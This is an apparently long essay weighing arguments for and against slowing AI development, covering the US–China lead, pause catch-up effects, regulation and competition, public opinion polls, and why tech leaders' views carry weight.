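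Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports. Chinese laboratories may be training their models, perhaps unintentionally, on material that resembles the public questions. This is a reason to distrust the smallest estimates, such as the 3% difference on one public benchmark in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and to train their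 models on the outputs of American ones.

China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled and rented chips, so the gap between the two countries' total computing power is smaller than the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's.

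If the United States slows down alone, the time it can gain before China draws level is equal to its lead. Suppose the lead is *L* months and American progress slows to a fraction *s* of China's speed. The lead then lasts for

*L* / (1 − *s*) months

If American companies had a seven-month lead, they could stop completely for seven months before rivals caught up. They could instead continue at half speed for 14 months, but their models would improve by seven months' worth of normal progress in that time. Either way, safety researchers would gain only seven months, less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

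Slower American progress might also slow China, which the calculation does not allow for. Many observers believe that Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress by learning from the outputs of American models, though several of the laboratories deny it. Catching up is also easier than overtaking, because a follower already knows which methods work.

Export controls could lengthen the US lead over China, and Amodei supports them partly for this reason. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel long enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Some worried about Chinese advantages that matter little for the most capable models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced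 chips to turn the extra power into useful computing. Developing American AI faster would also lengthen the lead, but it would defeat the purpose of gaining time to slow down.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, draws a different conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far more time than the United States can gain alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

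A short lead can make such a deal easier, because a country that expects to win easily has little reason to accept limits, and one that is far behind will not want to make its weakness permanent. In 1964 the Soviet Union, which had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, rejected an American proposal to freeze the number each side held. By 1972 the two countries were roughly level, and they signed their first agreement to limit these missiles.

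The two countries may also have a stronger shared interest than ordinary rivals. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that AI differs from a normal arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. If both governments believed this, neither would want to finish first with a system it could not control. So far neither has shown much sign of believing it. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown that company leaders proposed in September 2026, and that Beijing called their warnings fearmongering.

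Any agreement would also need inspections. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The ban had no inspectors, and a germ laboratory is easy to hide. Large data centres are visible to satellites, as missile silos were. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to work out how much power its chips could use, and estimated the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing or what researchers have discovered, so inspectors would also need access to the buildings.

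Rivalry with China is therefore a strong objection to a long American slowdown and a weak one to a short slowdown. It makes a joint slowdown that both sides can verify harder to achieve, but it is not a reason to oppose one.

### Would progress catch up after a pause?

Even a worldwide pause might delay AI progress by less time than the pause lasts. If governments forbid large training runs for a year, companies can still buy chips and look for better methods. When the year ends, they can use what they have accumulated in a much larger run. AI researchers call this stock of unused resources an overhang.

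The size of the effect depends on how much progress continues during the pause. Let *f* be the fraction that continues and *T* the length of the pause. Dangerous AI then arrives later by

(1 − *f*) × *T*

and the pause ends with a sudden jump worth *f* × *T* of ordinary progress. If nothing continues, a one-year pause gains a full year and there is no jump. If three-quarters of progress continues, the pause gains three months, and nine months' worth of improvement arrives at once.

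A sudden jump in AI capabilities could be more dangerous than steady progress, because researchers would have no chance to study the models in between and governments would have less warning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), writing that building advanced AI sooner would probably make the final stage more gradual because there would be fewer spare chips. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. Someone mainly worried about spare chips would want fewer chips, so the plan is hard to reconcile with Altman's argument, although it does not show that the argument is wrong.

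Lifland's estimates suggest that catch-up can undo almost all of the delay from a narrow pause. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that a six-week pause of this kind would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

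The same model gives much better results for a waiting period before companies can use each new AI model in their own research. AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so the wait slows the process that would otherwise make catching up possible. Waiting 60 to 90 days for every improved AI model would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are uncertain and come from people who favour slowing AI, but they also include a result that advocates would not want, since they make Anthropic's delay look almost useless.

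Governments could also limit the supply of chips so that fewer pile up, or raise the ceiling on training gradually when a pause ends. Some of the chips might never pile up anyway, because investors pay for data centres expecting better models to earn money, and a long pause would make that less likely. Better methods are harder to restrain, since researchers can find some with small experiments.

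The catch-up argument applies to any pause that doesn't limit chips or research, even if every country joins. It is a reason to limit chips or the use of AI in AI research rather than briefly halt training. It also weakens the argument that delay would cause deaths, because a pause with little effect on when dangerous AI arrives would also have little effect on when cures do.

### Permissionless innovation

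The arguments about rivals and catch-up are reasons to think a slowdown would fail. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, worries more about what would happen if it succeeded. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. Like Max More, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction.

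Thierer builds on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose book *Searching for Safety* (1988) criticizes the precautionary principle. Wildavsky argued that a rule against trying anything before we know it is safe defeats itself, because we usually learn what is safe by trying things. A society that forbids every risky trial also gives up inventions that would have made it safer. Like Narayanan and Kapoor after him, he favored building resilience over trying to predict every danger.

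A regulator's incentives add to the problem. If an official approves a product that kills people, the victims can be identified and the official may lose his job. If he blocks one that would have saved people, hardly anyone finds out who they were. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by such caution in a 1973 study of American drug rules. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress passed a law that required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it, in addition to the existing requirement to show that it was safe. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used the years before 1962 to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and found that the law explained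 essentially all of the decline. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that overall the law hurt them about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

Later economists questioned how much of the decline the law had caused and how much harm the decline had done. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so the American law probably explains part of the decline, but far from all of it. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected in 1975 that Peltzman had inferred the value of drugs from what people bought, even though doctors and patients often cannot tell whether a drug works. When the government reviewed more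 than 3,400 products introduced before the law, it found about 1,050 ineffective.

Peltzman's study still supports the general claim that safety rules can prevent many inventions. But a bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. People can learn from such mistakes, as with Crawford's boilers and aircraft. They may be unable to do so if a single mistake is both enormous and permanent.

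Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examined this possibility in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model a new technology makes industries more productive, but nobody knows whether it is of a dangerous kind that will eventually cause a disaster. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that are using the technology will be unable to give it up. An industry should adopt it only when

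*b* > *q* × *λ* × *D*

Here *b* is the industry's gain from a year of use, *q* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and *D* is the total harm a disaster would cause.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an industry would gain $10 billion a year from a technology that has a 20% probability of being dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of a disaster this year is then 2%. If the disaster would cost $50 billion and the industry could then stop using the technology, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the industry should go ahead. But if it could not stop, it would lose $50 billion every year forever. With future losses discounted at 5% a year, the total harm is $1 trillion and the expected loss is $20 billion, so the industry should wait.

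Waiting helps because people learn. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. After *t* years the probability has fallen from *q*₀ to

*q*₀e^(−*λt*) / (1 − *q*₀ + *q*₀e^(−*λt*))

In the example, it reaches 10% after about eight years, and from then on the gain exceeds the expected loss. Industries where a disaster would do little harm can start at once, while those where it would do the most harm should wait longest.

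Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude, surprisingly, that adoption should sometimes be slower when a technology improves faster. Suppose that in the example both the yearly gain and the yearly harm grow by 3% a year. An industry that adopts too early could be stuck with growing harm, so the total harm rises to 250 times a year's gain instead of 100. The industry should now wait about 18 years. This result depends on the harm growing along with the technology's power, which seems plausible for AI that criminals can misuse or that people cannot control.

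Private companies would not wait this long on their own, because other people would bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single tax on all uses would help but usually not be enough, because the risk differs between industries.

Defenders of permissionless innovation can reply that the basic model makes learning too easy, because in it people learn as time passes, even if few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly by using the technology, slow adoption also means slow learning, and Wildavsky's case for small trials becomes stronger. The model is also about how fast industries should adopt AI, not how fast companies should train it. It supports a pause on training only if training, or a company's own use of its AI systems, could cause permanent harm before anyone else adopts them.

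The argument for permissionless innovation applies to a worldwide slowdown as much as to a national one, and perhaps more. If only one country restricts a technology, it can still learn from the others, as American regulators could learn from the use of new drugs in Europe. A worldwide pause would cut off that evidence too. The argument is most convincing for uses of AI where mistakes are small and correctable, and least convincing for systems that might escape control.

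### Would safety rules protect the largest companies?

Many opponents of AI regulation expect the largest companies to gain from it. A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts the smallest most. If an audit costs $2 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue pays 20%. Investors may then decide that the start-up is not worth funding, and the large company would face one fewer potential rival.

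Something like this happened after the European Union's privacy law took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

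The privacy law applied to companies of almost every size, but many AI safety rules apply only above a threshold. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model does not have to file anything under that law. Such rules put most of the cost on the large companies that critics expect to benefit from them.

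A computing threshold that only a few companies reach today will cover many more as chips become cheaper, unless the government raises it. Some companies may stay just below it to avoid the rules. Computing power is also an imperfect sign of danger. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. If better methods make small models dangerous, a government has to choose between missing some of the risk and imposing costs on small developers.

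Apart from paperwork, the effect of a slowdown on competition would depend on its form. A fixed ceiling on capability would hurt the leading companies most, because they would have to stop while their rivals caught up. Limiting the pace of development equally for all companies would tend to keep them in their present order. A licence that only a few companies could obtain would help those companies even more by keeping newcomers out.

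It therefore matters who sets the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Karpf does not think an industry should regulate itself. Competition law is also an obstacle, because rivals that agree to limit output may be forming a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

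The concentration argument is therefore strongest against private agreements and against rules that cost every developer the same amount, whether one country or every country adopts them.

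## How common is opposition to slowing AI, and what predicts it?

Few Americans say slowing AI would be bad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 13% thought slowing AI development would be a bad thing and 55% a good thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other third were not sure or did not answer.

Pollsters who ask about the current pace of AI development also find that few people want it to go faster. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Some of those who thought the pace was about right might accept a modest slowdown, so they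 are hard to classify. If all of them would oppose one, opponents make up about a third of American adults, compared with about an eighth on the Reuters/Ipsos question.

Both polls took place soon after several AI company leaders called for slower development, and 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed that news. But earlier polls also found concern about AI's pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of Americans in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. A think tank that favours caution released the 2023 poll, but its results are similar to those of pollsters with no stake in the matter.

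### How the question changes the answer

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The country can slow down and still stay ahead only until it uses up its lead, which is probably less than a year.

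Some pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and about eight in ten chose the careful approach. Hardly anyone is against safety, so both questions make caution the easy answer. Even so, mentioning rivals seems to matter, because only 13% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll called a slowdown bad, fewer than the 23% who put staying ahead first.

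Groups with a position on AI tend to ask poll questions that favor it. TechNet, which represents technology companies, reports in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) that 69% of voters are concerned that other countries are moving faster on AI, which could threaten American security. The question's wording includes the security threat. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 pause letter, found that nearly three-quarters of adults support "slow, heavily regulated development" of advanced AI. That phrase joins two policies, so a person who wants strict rules but has no opinion about speed will probably agree, and could also share the concern in TechNet's poll.

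Support may be much lower when people are asked about slowing AI deliberately. In a survey by researchers from MIT and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, only 38% backed doing so, though the sample was small and the exact figure is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that some people think AI is moving too fast but doubt that anyone would slow it down competently or fairly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI.

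Because support is this low, politicians cannot assume that all of the 64% who think AI is moving too fast favour a pause. But the 62% who withheld support do not necessarily want AI to go faster, since some may be unsure about the policy.

### Who wants AI to keep its speed?

Republicans are less worried about the pace of AI development than Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap around the start of June, 71% to 66%. The parties may have moved apart after Trump rejected a slowdown in September, although the polls used different samples and questions.

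Faith in technology probably does not explain the gap between the parties. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to promote technological innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats care more about the environment. Republicans who object to slowing AI may therefore be more concerned about China than about technological progress.

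Age is a less reliable predictor. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60, but YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to be content with the pace (28% to 18%). In a poll about how fast people are starting to use AI, rather than how fast it is being developed, voters aged 65 and over were among the most likely to find it too fast, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Young people may worry more about where AI is heading but be more comfortable with the products.

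Americans who use AI heavily are more hopeful about it than those who don't use it, but more of them still expect a negative impact than a positive one. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans what impact they expected AI to have on the country. Among heavy users, 23% expected a positive impact and 34% a negative one, compared with 11% and 46% among people who did not use AI. Using AI may make people more hopeful about it, or hopeful people may use it more.

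The largest difference is between the public and the people who build AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster pace, 35% a slower one and 27% no change. Fewer than one in ten American voters wanted faster progress that year. Opinion may have shifted since then, as AI has improved a great deal.

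Researchers might want faster progress because they know more about AI, because their careers depend on it or because optimists are more likely to choose the field. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that expertise does not produce agreement, since the researchers were split almost evenly.

### Does optimism about science predict optimism about AI?

If techno-optimism explains why people oppose slowing AI, then people who think well of technology in general should at least think well of AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) tested this using answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about politics, religion, family and society. Among the 33,803 people who took a side on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% thought it was good.

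Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict each person's view of AI from 287 other pieces of information, including education, religion and trust in institutions. The best predictor was whether the person thought that science and technology make the world better or worse. They also trained ten models for each country, each on a different sample of people. In 20 of the 24 countries, the science question was among the ten best predictors in at least half of the models. No other question ranked that highly that often in more than five countries.

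Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model would correctly identify the optimist about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without the science question, it would still be right about 75% of the time. Most of what we learn from that question about a person's view of AI can therefore be worked out from their other answers, such as whether they want experts to make decisions or went to university.

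Broader worldviews predict even less. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, leaving out their views of AI. In the group most favourable to AI, secular people who were liberal about private life and had little confidence in institutions, 62% thought AI was good. In the least favourable group, religious people with traditional views on the family, 49% did. But the groups account for only 0.7% of the variation in people's views, so two people from the same group are almost as likely to disagree about AI as two people from different groups.

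The link between optimism about science and optimism about AI also depends on the country. Flanders and Nungsari divided the 24 countries into three clusters with similar values and calculated how much more likely people were to favour AI if they were one standard deviation more optimistic about science. (A standard deviation is roughly the distance between a typical person and the average.)

| Countries | People favourable to AI, among those who took a side | Increase for one standard deviation more optimism about science |
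|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | No clear link |
| Mixed: Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | 8.0 points |
| Secular and liberal: Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | 14.3 points |

The religious and traditional countries were the least optimistic about science but the most favourable to AI, so people there must have other reasons for welcoming it. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that traditional values can coexist with hopes for AI when people connect it with national strength or competent authority, but they did not test this. The figure for support may also be too high because it excludes people who had never heard of AI or had no opinion, who were numerous in Egypt and Indonesia.

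In the secular countries, which include the United States, the link is strong enough to matter, but it is only a correlation. Optimism about science may make people welcome AI, but good experiences with AI may also improve their opinion of science. People in a cheerful mood may also answer both questions positively, and the questions were numbered only three apart in the survey. Flanders and Nungsari describe their analysis as exploratory, and it uses provisional data.

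### Can people like AI and still want to slow it?

The World Values Survey question was about whether AI is good for humanity, not how fast companies should develop it. Buterin and Amodei both expect great benefits from AI, and both want to slow it down in some way. Many ordinary people also seem to hold both views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, while 42% expect AI to have a negative effect on the country. So at least 23% want more regulation but don't expect a negative effect.

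Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues studied support for using AI separately from support for governing it. Their surveys, published in 2023, asked 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science about six uses of AI. Respondents who expected more benefit from AI supported its use more, but expected benefit did not predict their views on governing it. Attitudes to AI were also related to cultural values, including individualism (in such research, a dislike of government interference in people's choices) and general scepticism about technology. The technology workers supported using AI more than the public did, but they were not more supportive of regulating it.

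Pew also found that AI experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public, but about as likely to worry that the government would regulate it too little. In its 2024 comparison of the public with more than 1,000 American AI experts, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more about too little regulation than too much.

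Supporting regulation also differs from supporting a slowdown, since an expert could favor strict rules on the use of AI in hiring and oppose any limit on training. Still, these studies undermine the idea that people oppose restraint because they expect good things from AI. A dislike of government interference may be the more important part of the worldview, and it is also the part that the Californian version added to an older faith in progress.

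### Is faith in progress a substitute for control?

Some psychologists think people believe in progress partly because the belief is comforting. People dislike feeling that events are random. When they have little control over their own lives, they may find it reassuring to think that a god, a strong government or scientific progress keeps the world in order.

Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2010. They made some participants feel that they lacked control, and those participants defended the idea of human progress more strongly than the others. Because the researchers decided who would feel this way, the difference is evidence that feeling a lack of control caused the stronger defense. But the experiments measured a brief change in what people said, so they don't explain why someone believes in progress for decades.

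In 2016, Olga Stavrova and colleagues used survey data from 72 countries to study lasting beliefs about scientific and technological progress. People who believed in such progress tended to be more satisfied with their lives and to feel more in control. The researchers think the belief gives people a sense of control, which makes them happier. It could equally be that people whose lives are going well feel in control and conclude that the world is getting better.

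Related experiments have a mixed record. A well-known study had suggested that a loss of control strengthens belief in a God who directs events, but when Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated it in two countries in 2018, they found no effect. Their study was about religion, so it does not refute the findings on progress, but it is a reason not to rely on a few small experiments.

The theory is also hard to apply to AI. A new vaccine gives people more control over a disease, but many people fear that AI will take control away. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So someone who feels powerless might put their faith in AI or want to stop it.

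Flanders and Nungsari's results are mixed on whether people with less control over their lives put more faith in technology. In the secular countries, people who scored high on a measure of human agency were slightly less favourable to AI, which fits this idea, but the measure combined personal autonomy with political participation and membership of organizations. One group of disadvantaged people who took little part in public life probably had less control over their lives than most, yet they were less favourable to AI than average, at 53%.

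The experiments make it plausible that a need for control strengthens some people's belief in progress. But no study has shown that this need makes people oppose slowing AI, and nobody has tested the several steps between believing in progress and holding a view about AI policy.

### Jobs and shares

Many people suspect the motive is simply self-interest. They expect people who would gain from AI to want it sooner and people who would lose their jobs to want it later.

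CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. In an earlier poll, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want to restrict it, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026).

But people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the economy may still feel secure in their own. In the September poll, workers tended to expect fewer jobs overall, yet more of them thought AI would make their own work easier than harder. In the ABC News poll, half of Americans likewise said that AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said that it was good for society. At least 8% must therefore think that AI is good for them but not for society, a combination hardly anyone would choose if people judged AI only by their own interests.

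Political scientists would expect this. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the research in 1990 and concluded that self-interest usually has little influence on what Americans think about public policy. They found exceptions where people's stakes were large and clear, as when homeowners voted on their own property taxes. Most people's stake in the pace of AI is neither large nor clear. About six in ten Americans own shares, many through funds that hold the big technology companies, but only 13% call a slowdown bad.

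Self-interest probably matters more for founders, investors and AI researchers than for the public, because their stakes are large and clear. A pause could cost an AI company's owners billions of dollars and leave researchers without the work they trained for. However, none of the surveys above measured how much AI stock people owned.

An experiment on a different subject shows that owning investments can change people's political opinions. Before the Israeli election of 2015, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis small investments in Israeli or Palestinian assets, whose value might depend on the prospects for peace. Recipients became about four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. Jha and Shayo think that owning the assets led people to learn more about the economic costs of conflict. If they are right, an investor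 in AI may read more about its benefits and sincerely come to expect greater ones. The beliefs of someone whose income depends on warning about AI might change in the same way.

### What technology entrepreneurs believe

The best evidence on the politics of people with large stakes is a survey of technology founders and executives by Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra. They compared the founders and executives with campaign donors from both parties and with the general public.

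The entrepreneurs supported redistribution, including higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, and were also liberal on social questions and trade. Few other wealthy Americans combine such views with hostility to regulation. Rich Republicans tend to oppose both redistribution and regulation, while rich Democrats tend to support both.

Broockman and colleagues think this combination comes partly from values that the entrepreneurs held before they became rich. Simple greed does not explain it, because higher taxes on the rich would cost the entrepreneurs money. To test the role of earlier values, the researchers also surveyed students at Stanford University. Computer science students, many of whom would go on to work in the industry but had no companies to protect yet, differed from biology students in much the same way as the entrepreneurs differed from other Democrats.

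Self-interest could still play a part. A founder usually has most of her wealth in one company, so a rule that keeps its main product off the market could cost her nearly everything, whereas a higher tax rate would take only a share of her earnings. She could also support higher taxes in a survey knowing that her answer would not raise them. And a student who hopes to start a company already has some reason to dislike regulation.

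The survey took place in 2017, when hardly anyone was proposing to slow AI, and its questions were about redistribution and regulation in general. An entrepreneur who thinks labour laws make it too hard to dismiss workers might still want to limit the training of dangerous AI systems. To find out how much self-interest matters, researchers could ask founders about such limits while they own AI companies and again after they sell them.

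## Why are tech leaders heard so widely, and do people believe them?

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, and few founders and investors are trying to persuade them otherwise. Yet anyone who follows the debate has heard the arguments against slowing down. Tech leaders can pay to spread their views, but people also listen to them because they are successful, some of them run AI companies, and journalists often quote them. People may listen without believing them, and only a third of Americans have confidence in tech leaders.

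### Why people listen to the successful

People learn most skills by copying others, and they do best if they copy someone good. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that natural selection therefore favoured people who sought out the most successful person around and treated that person with respect. A young man who wants to learn from the best hunter in the camp has to spend time near him, so he offers the hunter praise and favours in return for his company. Henrich and Gil-White call the status that comes from this voluntary respect "prestige" and distinguish it from dominance, which rests on force or threats.

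A young man learning to hunt cannot be sure why a successful hunter does well. It might be his arrows, his patience or what he eats, so it makes sense to copy much of what he does. A newcomer to the camp may not know who hunts well, but he can see whom the others follow, so people who already have attention attract more of it. On this theory, people listen to Elon Musk about AI partly because his companies built reusable rockets and popular electric cars, and partly because so many others already listen to him.

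Maciej Chudek and colleagues tested part of the theory on three- and four-year-olds in 2012. The children saw two adults do things differently while bystanders watched only one. Ten seconds of the bystanders' attention more than doubled the odds that a child would copy the watched adult. But the effect was strongest for the kind of activity the bystanders had been watching, so even small children do not assume that someone good at one thing is good at everything.

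The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for cases where people who are competent in one field pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples in *Epistemic Trespassing* is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. Pauling later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, and careful trials found that they did not work. Ballantyne concludes that we should doubt the judgment of trespassers. In *Technological trespassers*, Bowles applies the term to people in the technology industry.

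AI experts can also trespass on other fields. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Nine years later the United States had a shortage of radiologists. Hinton understood how computers recognize images, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. He is now one of the best-known people warning about AI, so people on both sides of the debate can make this mistake.

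One objection to Ballantyne is that somebody has to decide where one field ends and the next begins. Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to decide. This is a serious problem for the debate about slowing AI, which involves computer science, economics, medicine and relations with China. Nobody is an expert in all of these, so if everyone stayed within their own field, nobody could say whether a slowdown was a good idea.

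*Mind the guardrails* (Levy and Varley) offers a more workable standard, under which people may judge matters outside their field if they have relevant skills and evidence and know whose opinions to take very seriously. Amodei came close to meeting this standard when he predicted faster cures, because he discussed at length why experiments and clinical trials are slow. Andreessen did not meet it when he dismissed the idea of AI killing people as a category error, because he did not answer the argument most safety researchers make. A safety researcher who predicts how Beijing would respond to a treaty should likewise know what China specialists think.

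### What company leaders know

The heads of AI companies are speaking within their expertise when they talk about what their own models can do, and they often know this months before anyone else. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its leaders knew how capable the model was seven months before most people did. Company leaders also know how many chips they have ordered and which of their experiments have failed. This knowledge is a good reason to take their forecasts of AI progress seriously.

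Tech leaders' private information is mostly about the technology, so it is a weaker reason to trust their views on whether to slow down. That question also depends on how governments, rivals and hospitals will respond. Outsiders usually cannot check the information, and the leaders choose how much of it to reveal. Investors such as Andreessen may hear a lot from founders, but they do not run the experiments themselves.

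Inside knowledge does not guarantee accurate forecasts. In April 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Teslas would be able to work as driverless taxis in 2020. He knew more about Tesla's software than almost anyone, but the company did not open even a small robotaxi service until 2025. Insiders also disagree with one another. LeCun, when he was at Meta, and Amodei disagreed about the danger of extinction from AI, which suggests that inside knowledge does not settle how dangerous AI is.

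### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast can also change what happens. Sociologists who study expectations, such as Harro van Lente, describe how a widely shared prediction about a technology can turn into a target that companies feel they have to meet. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chip makers planned their products around his forecast because they expected their rivals to do the same. Their suppliers developed the necessary machines in time, and the forecast held for decades.

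Something similar may be happening with AI. When a well-known chief executive says that human-level AI is a few years away, investors put up money for data centres and talented engineers apply for jobs. Competitors spend more because they fear being left behind. This spending brings human-level AI closer, even if the executive had little evidence for the forecast. Prestige matters because investors would ignore the same forecast from an unknown person.

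However, confidence can attract money to a technology that never works. Elizabeth Holmes raised more than $700 million for Theranos by promising to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Even with the money, Theranos could not do this, and a court later convicted her of fraud.

Claims that nobody can slow AI deserve particular care because, if tech leaders persuade governments that a slowdown is impossible, governments will not attempt one and the claims will seem to have been right. Warnings about AI have more complicated effects. An executive who says his product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that it will be very powerful, which may speed up its development. But if governments act on the warning, they may prevent the disaster he described.

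### How much of the news comes from industry?

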